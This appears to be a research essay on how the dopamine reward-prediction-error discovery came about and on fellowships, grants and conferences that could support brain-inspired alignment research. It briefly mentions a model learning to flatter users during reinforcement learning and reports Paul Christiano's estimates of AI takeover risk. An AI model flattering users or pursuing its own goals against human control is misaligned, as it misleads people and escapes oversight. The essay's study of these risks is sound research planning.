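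Fellowships have reason to recruit from many fields, because nobody knows which one holds the missing idea. A programme that took only neuroscientists would depend entirely on neuroscience having it. The leader of the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, who writes as clem_acs, argues that progress on basic questions about minds and agency is more likely with more people working from as many perspectives as possible. In the same post, clem_acs says that this kind of work benefits greatly from close contact with experiments. Such contact is harder to arrange in a short programme that covers many fields.

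These are strong arguments for a short first stage, but they don't show that everyone should leave after it. Weronika Żurek, whose review the audit also cites, estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and suggests that the field needs senior mentors more than junior researchers. Another general fellowship would mostly add junior researchers. A programme designed to train people in both fields could keep its broad intake and change what some of its fellows do.

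### Two people and one dataset

A programme could start by admitting a neuroscientist and an alignment researcher as a pair, and giving them a shared dataset and neighbouring desks so that they could answer each other's questions throughout the day. PIBBSS already brings the two fields together, but usually the neuroscientist is the fellow and the alignment researcher is a mentor who meets them occasionally.

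An alignment researcher and a neuroscientist could study the open Olmo models together without first mastering each other's fields. The alignment researcher could trace when a model begins to flatter its users during reinforcement learning. The neuroscientist could look for signals inside the model that rise and fall with reward, and test whether each has its own neutral point, as dopamine neurons do. Together they could test whether flattery first appears when the more optimistic signals grow stronger.

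For this to work, the data would have to be ready on the first day, as Uchida's recordings were for DeepMind. The pair would also need to make a prediction before looking at the data, because a large model contains so many signals that they could find a pattern to fit almost any theory. Both would also have to gain from the result. A neuroscientist may need a journal paper, while an alignment researcher may prefer to publish online within weeks. This conflict slowed some PIBBSS fellows in 2022. If the programme resolved it at the start, a pair could probably finish something useful in three months.

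### A desk in a neuroscience laboratory

A programme could also send alignment researchers to work among experimenters. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York developed a similar scheme for AI experts, who learn the basics of brain biology by working in its neuroscience laboratories. The laboratory's *NeuroAI program connects AI experts with neuroscientists* describes the aim as AI that thinks more like people, so a version for alignment researchers would have to add a focus on safety. AcademicJobs' *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Jobs* advertises shorter summer placements for AI students under the laboratory's neuroscience faculty, who include specialists in rodent cognition and social behaviour.

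London would be a convenient place to try this. MATS and Anthropic both have workspace for fellows there, as do the Gatsby Unit and the experimenters at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and public tools, so they could do much of their work in another laboratory.

The choice of host laboratory would matter more than providing a desk. A laboratory that studies vision could teach a visitor a lot of neuroscience but nothing about where values come from. One that studies social behaviour would be better, but only if the relevant experiment were already running, because a visitor with three months can't wait for new animals and equipment. The host would need a reason to spend time on someone who will soon leave, such as help with a large set of recordings or videos. The programme would have to accept that the visitor might go home without a paper. The visitor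 should bring back a sense of what experimenters can measure, so that someone with a theory of sympathy could ask for a recording that a laboratory can make.

### Two years for a few

Extending a fellowship to two years would give a fellow as much time as Dayan had at Salk. Besides its summer fellowship, Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) has sought funding for six-month affiliate positions and later advertised two-year positions with the Fields Institute in Toronto for mathematicians who work on understanding AI systems. It could use a similar arrangement for neuroscientists, but would need a laboratory as its partner.

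Organisers would have a reason to keep the short fellowship as a trial for choosing these fellows, because three months of joint work should reveal more than an application form. But MATS accepts four in five of the people who ask for an extension, so its extension process gives it little practice at choosing one or two people from a cohort of 20. Organisers would also need to look beyond whether a candidate's project succeeded, since the best candidate might be a neuroscientist whose project failed but who kept finding flaws in everyone's comparisons between brains and machines.

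The fellow would need a supervisor in each field and some prospect of a job at the end. Fellows in 2024 wanted more structured support after only three months, and two years on a question that few departments recognise could damage an academic career. A partner university could reduce that risk by offering a post that counts as ordinary postdoctoral research.

Kidd's argument about time applies most strongly here. A fellow who started in January 2027 would finish in January 2029, which may be late if Kidd is right about how soon artificial general intelligence will arrive. Animal experiments can't go much faster, but the fellow could work on open models from the first day. The safest two-year project would therefore produce results about AI systems in its first few months, while the fellow was still learning to record neural activity in mice.

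## Money that could wait

Two years is long for an alignment fellowship, but the funding behind the dopamine result lasted much longer and had fewer conditions. Two of the projects that led to that result began in 1977. In Massachusetts, the US Air Force started paying for a study of whether neurons seek pleasure. In Switzerland, Schultz took a junior university post and began to build a laboratory in an empty room. The two projects came together about twenty years later, though nobody had planned it.

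### A theory from an Air Force base

The Massachusetts project began with Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Klopf theorized that animals and even single neurons try to get as much pleasure as they can. He called this "heterostasis", in contrast to homeostasis, which means keeping important quantities such as body temperature steady. Biologists generally thought living things aimed for homeostasis, but Klopf considered it a means to an end. Barto, interviewed with Sutton for Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, calls the theory "kind of a crazy idea", because researchers at the time treated neurons as logic gates.

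Klopf got the Air Force to fund an investigation of his theory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Three computer science professors led the project, according to Barto's fuller account in Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*. They were Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, who was also a physician and neurophysiologist. Arbib had founded the university's Center for Systems Neuroscience, where computer scientists and engineers mixed with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, which Barto says very few places encouraged at the time. The project therefore had something like a joint laboratory, as well as a funder willing to wait for results.

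The professors hired Barto as a postdoctoral researcher in 1977. Sutton had found Klopf's work in the Stanford library and written to him, and on Klopf's advice he came as a graduate student about a year later. Another student, Charles Anderson, followed. The Air Force asked only for annual reports and a final report. For about five years Barto did not have to teach, attend faculty meetings, go to conferences or publish. The reports were easy to write because the group was learning so much, and the professors left the newcomers alone because they saw this.

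The group used the time to compare Klopf's theory with decades of earlier work. They dropped parts of the theory but kept the idea that neurons learn only from feedback on how well they have done, as reinforcement learners do today. Most machine learning programs of the day learned from correct answers instead.

They also discovered that the idea was old. In 1948 Alan Turing had proposed a machine driven by pleasure and pain, and some of the earliest learning programs borrowed from experiments on animals. Later researchers had largely abandoned this approach, so Barto describes the project as a rediscovery. The group probably could not have made it without years to read psychology, engineering and the history of its own field.

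Sutton set out temporal-difference learning in his doctoral thesis in 1984, seven years after the grant began. In a 1983 paper, the group applied reinforcement learning to a standard control problem, and that paper later became one of its most cited. But few people cited any of this work at first, and a funder who counted citations in the mid-1980s would have had little reason to continue. The National Science Foundation continued the funding through its division for electrical, communications and cyber systems, and also asked only for reports. Barto and Sutton received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, 47 years after the first Air Force funding.

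Barto wrote his account to defend federal spending on basic research, and one success can't show how often such freedom produces nothing useful. That success also depended on Klopf, an unusual Air Force official who believed in the theory, found the money and even recruited a student. Without someone like him, the Air Force might have rejected an applicant with the same idea, however willing it was to wait for results.

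### A permanent post in Fribourg

Schultz had a low-level but permanent post in Fribourg and modest grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation that he could more or less rely on. He remembers having all the time in the world. Nobody else was making similar recordings, so he had no competitors, and hardly anyone at conferences noticed his work.

He needed the time. He couldn't buy good metal electrodes, so he learned to make his own under a microscope. Two young technicians in the university workshop helped him build the rest of the equipment. He then spent several months making weekly recordings from an anaesthetised monkey to be sure he could recognise a dopamine neuron before he tried recording from one in a monkey performing a task.

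Schultz's first results were an embarrassment. In 1983 he and his first graduate student, André Ruffieux, reported that some dopamine neurons changed their firing when monkeys moved. *Science* had rejected the paper at once, and Mahlon DeLong, a leading expert on that part of the brain, found no such changes in a better-controlled task. The burst at the food box was more convincing, but it was only a few extra impulses, and some colleagues made fun of it. When Schultz said he wanted to study reward, prominent movement researchers told him that everyone tried to keep reward out of their data.

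A funder who paid by results would probably have stopped supporting him around 1983. He had promised to explain how dopamine neurons contribute to movement, but the evidence looked weak and a better-known laboratory disagreed. Because his salary didn't depend on the answer, he could spend more years finding out what the neurons were responding to.

Neither project was expensive. The Air Force grant supported one postdoctoral researcher and, for much of the time, two students, and Schultz worked largely alone until the mid-1980s. Their funders mostly let a few people keep working when they had little to show. That is much cheaper than the Gatsby Foundation's gift or Astera's ten-year commitments, but it may be harder for a funder to defend, since an outsider can't easily tell whether a researcher with few results is working patiently or not working.

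### Grants for brain-inspired alignment

Today's alignment funders offer larger sums, but over shorter periods. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, created the *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*, which invites proposals to train AI systems on brain data, build simplified emulations of brains, develop safe brain–computer interfaces, or use the methods of neuroscience to look inside AI systems. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000, and earlier ones went to projects such as a cheaper protocol for mapping the brain's wiring. Foresight accepts multi-year projects, but it may pay for longer or larger ones in stages, with later payments depending on progress. It says it prefers practical approaches to "costly long-term research".

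That programme is winding down, at least in its original form. The Foresight Institute has announced a change of focus and said it would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. Its latest call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closed on 31 October 2026 and typically offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing power and desks in San Francisco or Berlin. Applicants have to use AI as the main tool of their research, and the neuroscience topic the call names is whole-brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a brain in software. Foresight judges proposals partly on whether they can make progress before artificial general intelligence arrives, and prefers concrete milestones within one to three years. A plan to record from the hypothalamus of mice for ten years to understand sympathy would do badly on almost all of these criteria.

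The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the much larger Alignment Project with companies, charities and other governments. The first round drew more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. In the three projects it describes as examples, one team is building an AI system that checks the reliability of its own information, a group of economists is studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, and physicists and others at Stanford are trying to make training more predictable. None of the three projects is about how a brain acquires values.

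The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the round awarded over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute funds them directly. Acceptable results include papers, code, experiments and prototypes. The institute states no preference between immediate and long-term benefits, and it welcomes theory. But its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for clear, tangible outputs, and the project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones.

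Those are reasonable ways to protect public money, but some of the rules would have suited the earlier exchange badly. Training is not an eligible cost, because the institute expects teams to have the necessary skills already, so Montague's neurobiology course at Woods Hole would not have qualified. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university, and Dayan worked at three institutions in the five years before the 1996 paper. A team that fails to finish may have to return part of the money unless it has a good reason.

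Researchers can't count on another grant either. In a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British government promised a second round that summer. The project's website now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of technical safety research. Its team in that area made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for work in 21 areas, none of which concerns the brain. It allowed proposals outside those areas but gave them lower priority. Coefficient Giving included "new moonshots" among the 21 because it acknowledged that all current approaches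 might fail to align superintelligent AI, but it set a high bar for them and encouraged applicants to choose something else. It also said openly that it favoured topics its evaluators knew. Work on Klopf's theory was funded in 1977 because someone on the funder's side knew the theory very well, and brain-inspired alignment may need a similar advocate.

Some safety grants last longer. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $5 million over one to three years for research on understanding and controlling advanced AI. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, Coefficient Giving also pays to bring people and organisations into the field, with grants that average about $300,000 and often last several years.

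| Programme | Size of grant | Length | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, neurotechnology | $10,000 to over $300,000 | Short or multi-year | Changing focus |
| Foresight Institute, AI hubs | Usually $30,000–$100,000 | Milestones in 1–3 years | Closed October 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £50,000–£1 million | Usually 6–24 months | Closed, with no repeat likely in 2026 |
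| Coefficient Giving, technical safety | $50,000–$5 million | Usually 6–24 months for a single project | Closed 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million | 1–3 years | Closed May 2026 |
| Coefficient Giving, building the field | About $300,000 on average | Often multi-year | Rolling applications |

A series of such grants could fund a laboratory, as Swiss grants funded Schultz's. But Schultz kept his job between grants, and an independent alignment researcher usually doesn't. The short programmes therefore suit a neuroscientist with a permanent post, who could use the money to add an alignment question to experiments that a public science funder already supports. Someone like Barto in 1977, with a new doctorate and an odd theory to examine, would have to produce something by the second year.

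### If the clock had stopped

Many alignment funders expect transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society, within years. This gives them a reason to hurry that the Air Force did not have. The table shows what funders would have had if the exchange between reinforcement learning and neuroscience had ended early.

| Time since 1977 | Massachusetts | Fribourg |
|---|---|---|
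| 3 years | The group was still comparing Klopf's theory with older ideas | Schultz's first paper on dopamine neurons in active monkeys was three years away |
| 10 years | Temporal-difference learning existed, but few people cited it | Schultz had published the burst at the food box but couldn't explain it |
| 20 years | Theorists had matched the algorithm to the recordings | The 1997 review had appeared |
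| 25 years | Barto and Sutton's textbook was four years old | Schultz had published the stricter test that Dickinson suggested |

On this schedule, even a ten-year grant would have funded both halves of the discovery but ended before anyone connected them. Alignment may not take as long, because part of the delay came from researchers not knowing about each other, and a theorist today can start with published recordings and a rough idea of where to look. But explaining how a learner comes to care about things is harder than explaining what a burst of neural firing means.

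Nobody knows how much time remains. Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens in the world. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he has no mathematical model behind the warning and calls any figure a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

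Those figures are compatible with a much longer wait. In its 2025 call, Coefficient Giving wrote that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that no one knew how long the current trend would last.

Christiano's urgency comes largely from what happened in the autumn of 2026. He says that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and he asks what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. Over two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he has low confidence in the data.

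### What ten years would buy

Suppose a funder promises a group £1 million a year for ten years. If transformative AI arrives after three, the group will have spent £3 million and, judging by the first row of the table, may have nothing usable. The other £7 million will have sat in reserve while urgent projects needed it. If transformative AI is 25 years away, the group can finish, and others will have 15 years to find the missing half and build on it.

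The funder can work out how valuable the slow project's result would have to be. Let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives before the slow project has a useful result. Assume that a quick project costs the same, is equally likely to succeed and stays useful however long AI takes. The slow project is the better choice only if its result would be worth more than 1 / (1 − p) times the quick project's. If methods designed for today's models will be obsolete by the time slower research produces results, the quick project is useful only when AI comes early, and the threshold falls to p / (1 − p).

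| p | Quick result stays useful | Quick result becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2 times | 0.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | Equal |
| 90% | 10 times | 9 times |

Christiano's 15% from September is too low to use as p because it covers only catastrophe within three years. A slow result would also come too late to matter if AI transformed society safely, or took five years to do it. If a funder puts p at 50%, the value required of a slow result is at most twice that of a quick one. A theory of how values form could easily be worth that much, if it is correct and applies to machines. At 90%, it becomes very hard to justify funding slow work.

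Brain-inspired research has also been slow. Mineault and colleagues, who want more of it, accept the common criticism that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to affect AI development. Few people understand both fields, and any who spend the next three years training mice will not be studying the models that companies are about to release. AI systems may also soon do much of the theoretical work, in which case a funder could save money by waiting for them.

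That last argument can also favour starting now. If AI makes theories easier to produce, theorists will need recordings to test them, and AI can't make mice mature faster. Recordings of social reward that begin in 2027 could be ready for a theory that nobody has thought of yet, as Schultz's were. Starting now would also make sense if governments or companies decide to slow AI down, which Christiano thinks they probably should. The extra years would most help groups that already had animals, equipment and trained people.

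Christiano's own work suggests that short timelines don't rule out slow research. His main job is to lead the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He evidently thinks the plan is worth having even though it may not be ready in time. But theory can speed up in ways that animal experiments can't, so his example supports Byrnes's kind of work more than it supports a new laboratory.

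Funding slow research would take little money from faster work. Adjusted for inflation, the Gatsby Unit's original £1 million a year is roughly 2% of what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave out in 2025. At that price, a funder who thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI will take more than ten years should probably support at least one group doing slow research. A funder who is nearly sure it will arrive in three years should not, unless the group's first results would help with existing models.

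A funder could take a middle course by promising ten years of support, paying one year at a time, and agreeing with the research group at the start on what would end the arrangement. Under the Alignment Project's rules, missed milestones can end a grant. For a group doing long-term work, the promise could instead depend on events outside the laboratory, such as AI systems taking over most alignment research. A bad year like Schultz's in 1983 would then not end the group's funding, and the funder could still move the money if time ran short.

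## Meetings and courses that brought the fields together

Long-term funding kept Barto's group and Schultz's laboratory going for years, but it did not bring them into contact. People who retell the dopamine story often credit conferences and courses with doing so. Schultz's memoir and the surviving programmes let us check what particular encounters led to. Meetings gave researchers a definition of reward, a new line of experiments and, in one case, a dataset. They seem to have contributed less to the 1996 match, because the theorists could work from published recordings.

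### Sardinia, Göttingen and Shanghai

By the summer of 1989, Schultz knew that dopamine neurons fired when a monkey touched food, but he had no definition of reward precise enough to test. "Reinforcement" also covered punishment, the everyday sense of a bonus for special effort was too narrow, and nobody can measure happiness in a monkey. He discussed the problem with Roy Wise, a neuroscientist who studied reward, at a conference in the Sardinian resort of Capo Boi. Back in Fribourg, Schultz defined rewards as things that make an animal learn, make it approach and choose things, and make it happy. He could test the first two effects, and he found the definition useful for years. Wise wasn't an expert on algorithms, so their talks didn't connect the two fields. But they probably made the connection easier later, because they directed Schultz towards learning, which the algorithms could explain.

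Schultz's meeting with Sutton at a neurobiology conference in Göttingen in 1995 did bring the two fields together, but it came three years after the Salk group had presented its own account. Its lasting result was the diagram Schultz prepared to explain his data to Sutton, a computer scientist. He had worked on it during long train journeys to visit his mother, and other outsiders could follow it too. He had it ready when *Science* invited him, Dayan and Montague to write their 1997 review, and he used it in a longer review the next year.

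The summer course where Uchida's student Starkweather met Botvinick is more likely to have led to a discovery, because the 2020 study of dopamine neurons followed it. According to the Harvard Gazette, Uchida encouraged her to take the course, which taught computational neuroscience at New York University's Shanghai campus. DeepMind might have approached Uchida's laboratory anyway, since the laboratory had published its findings, but Botvinick's group already knew someone there who understood both the recordings and some of the mathematics.

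### Sejnowski's summers at Woods Hole

Sejnowski tried to arrange such encounters. In 1984 he started a week-long workshop at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. *Workshop in Computational Neuroscience* (Sejnowski, 1995) reports that about 20 researchers attended each year, and that each speaker had 90 minutes to present and discuss a new finding. Every session paired an experimenter with a theorist. One session was in the morning and one in the evening, so people could talk in small groups in the afternoons, and most evenings ended with beer and wine.

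There is no sign that theorists discovered Schultz's recordings there, though it would have been an ideal place to do so. The programmes for 1992, 1993 and 1994 don't list Schultz, Dayan or Montague, and most of the participants studied vision. *Woods Hole Workshop on Computational Neuroscience* (Sejnowski, 1997) reports that Schultz presented his dopamine data in August 1996. By then, Sejnowski's group had already published the match between the dopamine data and reinforcement learning.

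Woods Hole had a clearer effect on Schultz's later work. At one of Sejnowski's meetings there in the 1990s, he heard Paul Glimcher propose studying reward with the mathematics of economics, which treats value as subjective. Schultz had come across the idea as a student in lectures on game theory, and he went on to base much of his research on it. Some of his machine-learning colleagues wondered why he bothered with such biological details when the algorithms already worked well.

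His group first measured how much different amounts of juice were worth to a monkey, by finding the certain amount that it liked as much as a gamble. The results gave a utility function, u, which was steeper for some amounts than for others. The group then offered gambles with equal chances of a smaller amount, a, and a larger amount, b. When b arrives, the prediction error depends on what the neurons are counting:

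- in millilitres, the error is b − ½(a + b) = ½(b − a)
- in utility, the error is u(b) − ½[u(a) + u(b)] = ½[u(b) − u(a)]

When two gambles had the same gap between a and b, the neurons responded more strongly where u was steep. An error signal based on volume would have been the same for both gambles, so the neurons were signalling an error in what the juice was worth to the monkey. This result bears on the reward, r, which the original theory took for granted, and it grew out of a talk by someone from outside Schultz's usual circle.

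A 2003 workshop near San Diego may have helped this work along. It brought together 17 senior researchers, including Schultz, Dayan, Montague and Glimcher, and 12 students and postdoctoral researchers. Many of them had never met. In the Swartz Foundation's *Brains, Rewards and Game Theory* (2003), the organisers credit the discussions with new collaborations and major research projects, but they don't name any. Schultz's memoir suggests one possible example. John Allman and Colin Camerer of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) both attended the workshop. Around 2004, Schultz began visiting Caltech almost every year, first at Allman's invitation, and learned economics from Camerer and others. But he doesn't credit the workshop, and he and Allman had both been at Woods Hole in 1996.

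Courses gave people skills as well as contacts. A summer course in neurobiology at Woods Hole in 1978 completed Sejnowski's move from physics into neuroscience, according to The Scientist's *Physics Meets the Brain*. Montague (2026) lists the same course under 1985 in his curriculum vitae, five years before he arrived at Salk. In the 1980s, James Bower and Christof Koch founded a four-week course in computational neuroscience at Woods Hole. It overlapped with Sejnowski's workshop so that students could hear the workshop's speakers and be taught by them. The course reached its 25th year, and the Fairhall Lab, whose head once co-directed it, credits it with fostering many careers.

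### A place to publish early

The Salk theorists also needed somewhere to publish before neuroscience journals were ready for their work. They published at Neural Information Processing Systems (then NIPS, now NeurIPS), a machine-learning conference where models of the brain were welcome. In his lecture, Montague cites papers from three successive volumes of its proceedings, which present the group's 1993 learning rule, its work on bees, and Doya and Sejnowski's work on birdsong. The bee paper came out two years before a fuller version appeared in *Nature*.

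These papers presented the theory to people who already understood prediction errors, whereas the group struggled to publish its paper on monkeys. A conference that accepted papers on both learning algorithms and models of real neurons let the theorists write for both fields at once.

NeurIPS still accepts neuroscience papers and hosts workshops on the subject, but machine learning now dominates the programme. The conference has grown so large that two people with related work can easily miss each other. A neuroscientist who publishes there now has less reason to expect the rest of the audience to be interested.

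### A conference without papers

Reinforcement learning and neuroscience first got a regular joint meeting in 2013, sixteen years after the review by Schultz and colleagues, when the Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making (RLDM) began. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist and one of the founders, traces it to a taxi ride and to a scheme at Princeton that made it easy to start a conference. The founding committee consisted of Singh, Dayan, Sutton, Yael Niv, Elizabeth Phelps and Nicholas Roy. Three of them came mainly from the study of brains and behaviour and three from the study of machines.

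By Singh's account, the founders deliberately asked for abstracts instead of full papers, reviewed them lightly, and chose the main talks themselves. They also decided against archival papers, which become part of the permanent literature and usually can't be published again. The first announcement, RLDM (2012), described a single track of mostly invited talks and allowed authors to submit the same work anywhere else.

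These choices suited two fields that publish in different ways. For computer scientists, a paper at a leading conference is a finished publication that can help them get a job. Neuroscientists publish finished work in journals and use conferences to present work in progress. If RLDM had printed full papers, neuroscientists might have had to choose between attending and publishing in a journal. Strict review would also have been a problem, because reviewers can easily mistake unfamiliar work from the other field for bad work. The organisers could balance the fields by inviting speakers, and the single track meant that roboticists had no competing robotics session to attend during a talk on dopamine.

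The organisers have kept up this balance. In 2022 the conference had two general chairs, the computer scientist Michael Littman and the psychologist Catherine Hartley. They gave the opening talk of the main sessions together at the 2025 meeting in Dublin, where newcomers could choose between an introductory tutorial on the brain and one on reinforcement learning.

The first meeting drew more than 300 researchers, with about 30 talks and more than 140 posters, according to Piray (2013), in *At the 'Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making' conference*. Brown CS's *RLDM 2022 Brings Over 500 Reinforcement Learning Researchers To Brown* (2022) reports that attendance had passed 500 by 2022. That is healthy growth for a meeting held only every two or three years that gives its speakers no publication.

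RLDM now has a competitor for half of its audience. The Reinforcement Learning Conference began in 2024 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Barto and Sutton had worked, and drew 550 researchers. Scott Niekum, one of the organisers, told UMass Amherst that they wanted something smaller than AI events with over 15,000 people. The conference accepted 115 papers from nearly 300 submissions. It is held every year and publishes accepted papers in its own journal, according to Sony AI's *RLC 2024* (2024). A doctoral student in computer science who can afford only one trip has a good reason to choose it over RLDM. If enough do, RLDM could become a conference of brain scientists who use reinforcement learning.

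That hadn't happened by 2025. Judging by their titles, about 12 of the 28 talks in Dublin were mainly about artificial systems, and the speakers included prominent machine-learning researchers such as Doina Precup and Michael Bowling. But the organisers invite many of the speakers, so the mix of speakers might not reflect a change in the audience.

### Where alignment appears now

Cognitive Computational Neuroscience (CCN) is the other large meeting where an alignment researcher could meet both brain scientists and AI researchers. It began in 2017 to strengthen links between cognitive science, neuroscience and AI. The 2026 meeting ran for four days in August at New York University (CCN, 2026). Like RLDM, CCN has mainly a single track.

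The table shows how often alignment or the learning of values appeared in the titles of recent talks and sessions at the two conferences. A title counts if it refers to making AI systems safe or aligned, or to how a person, animal or machine acquires values. Titles that refer only to learning from reward don't count, because most of RLDM would then qualify. The figures come from RLDM's *Program at a Glance* (2025) and from CCN's *Contributed Talk Sessions* (2026) and timetable (2026).

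| Meeting | Part of the programme | Titles | On alignment or the learning of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLDM 2025 | Talks in the main sessions | 28 | 0 |
| RLDM 2025 | Tutorials | 4 | 0 |
| CCN 2026 | Sessions of contributed talks | 6 | 0 |
| CCN 2026 | Tutorials on the first day | 3 | 0 |

The count leaves out posters, workshops and keynotes. It is also cruder for CCN, where a talk about values could be in a session called "Learning & Memory". So the zeros show that alignment was not visible in these parts of the programmes, though somebody may still have discussed it.

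Some events covered subjects close to alignment. One RLDM talk was about human–AI collaboration. RLDM's *Reinforcement learning as a model of social behaviour and inference* (2025), a morning workshop in Dublin, would have been a natural place to discuss Byrnes's social rewards. *Computational Consciousness Science*, a one-day meeting before CCN 2026, gave the ethics of AI as one reason for its focus on consciousness. Astera's Doris Tsao gave the opening keynote, and CCN's *Thank You to Our Sponsors* (2026) lists Astera's neuroscience programme but no organisation that works mainly on alignment.

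Smaller meetings also connect research on brains and AI. The Computation and Cognition Symposium's *Join us for CCC 2026* (2026) announced a one-day symposium, with four invited talks planned on how AI, neuroscience and psychology inform one another. NeuroAI has its own workshops, including one planned for 2027. Two more series, Re-Align and UniReps, compare how brains and AI models represent the same things. Re-Align is short for "representational alignment", which refers to similarity between those representations. A session on that similarity would count in the table only if it also addressed what either system was trying to do.

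Alignment researchers have their own meetings. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs workshops for researchers from AI companies and universities and people who work on policy. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) took place just before NeurIPS, and the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) followed in March. Their programme committees had eight members in total, from AI companies, universities and non-profits, and neither workshop's page lists any of them as a neuroscientist. Many people at these workshops care about values, but someone with new recordings of social reward might not find anyone there who could judge the recordings.

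### A track or a new meeting?

A new conference would be premature. The first RLDM had enough work for 140 posters because people had been applying reinforcement learning to the brain for nearly twenty years. Brain-inspired alignment has a few theories of how values form and hardly any experiments that test them, so the same people would probably give the same talks every year. Experimenters would also have little reason to come. A neuroscientist who studies social behaviour in mice has to choose meetings that help with jobs and grants, and a conference on alignment wouldn't.

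Existing conferences accept proposals from outsiders. Anne Collins, one of RLDM's organisers, invited workshop proposals for the 2025 meeting about eight months ahead (Collins, 2024, *Call for Workshop Proposals*). Alignment researchers have proposed workshops at conferences in other fields. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals for 2025, including one on how people and AI systems adapt to each other. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on the same theme, planned for a 2026 conference on human–computer interaction.

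CCN's "generative adversarial collaborations" are better suited to brain-inspired alignment. The conference hosts a few each year, in which researchers who disagree plan joint research to settle the question. CCN's *Call for Proposals* recommends them for communities that may never have worked together. In 2026, each of the three groups had 15 minutes to present its debate to the whole conference, followed by a 90-minute workshop for interested attendees. One group asked whether NeuroAI uses the right methods to understand the mind and brain (CCN's *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2026)).

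A debate about values could ask whether the brain's reward circuits respond to the thought of an absent companion, as Byrnes proposes. He would have to say what he expects to see in a mouse, and a supporter of shard theory would have to say whether the answer matters to that theory. An experimenter could tell them what a lab can measure. They might at least leave with a prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, which neither theory has yet. Proposals for 2026 were due in March (CCN's *Call for GACs*, 2026), so if the calendar stays the same, a group has about three months to write one for 2027.

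The main weakness of this plan is that the right experimenters may not attend. CCN probably attracts few people who record from the mouse hypothalamus, judging by its sessions on vision, language and psychiatry. RLDM is probably closer to their work, since its 2025 programme included talks on dopamine, but its next meeting may not be until 2027 or 2028. Organisers would have to invite a few specialists in social behaviour by name and pay for their travel.

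A 90-minute workshop is also short. At Woods Hole, a single speaker had 90 minutes, and discussion could continue all afternoon. Someone could copy the Woods Hole format for about 20 people on the two days before CCN, when some of them would be travelling to New York or the next host city anyway. Each session would pair an experimenter with a theorist, as Sejnowski's did. If the same people kept returning with new results and others asked to join, that would be a good reason to start a separate meeting.

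Alignment programmes could use the summer courses sooner. A four-week course takes up a third of a 12-week fellowship, so fellows could go during the extension, once they have finished a project. Most would come back with a better idea of what neuroscientists can measure. One might also meet someone in Starkweather's position, who has the recordings to test a theory but hasn't yet heard of it.

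## How far these conditions explain the success

Most successful collaborations had a generous funder, a shared building and a few memorable meetings, but so did many that failed. A condition helps to explain the dopamine result only if it came before the result and made it more likely. Several of the best-known institutions began after the result, so they can't help to explain it.

### What was in place in time

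The Gatsby Unit opened in 1998 and RLDM first met in 2013, so neither can have contributed to the papers of 1996 and 1997. They may explain some of what followed, because they gave people from both fields a place to work and meet once there was a result to build on. The relevant date for the discovery itself is 1992, when the Salk group first presented its account at a conference.

| Condition | In place by 1992 | Added by 1997 | Added later |
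|---|---|---|---|
| Theory and recordings | Temporal-difference learning; recordings from the food box | Recordings from the task with lights and levers | Harvard's files, which DeepMind analysed |
| Joint laboratories | Sejnowski's group at Salk | A Sloan centre at Salk (1994) | Gatsby Unit, DeepMind |
| Patient funding | US government grants to Barto and Sutton's group; Schultz's permanent post; Howard Hughes money at Salk | More of the same | Gatsby's ten-year pledge |
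| Meetings | Sejnowski's workshop at Woods Hole; the NIPS conference | Schultz's meetings with Sutton and, at Woods Hole, with Sejnowski's circle | RLDM |

A table of institutions omits some useful preparation that no funder arranged. As a medical student in Heidelberg, Schultz also enrolled in undergraduate mathematics because he thought the brain was complex enough to need it. He credits a philosophy tutor there with his lasting wish to find simple concepts behind complicated facts.

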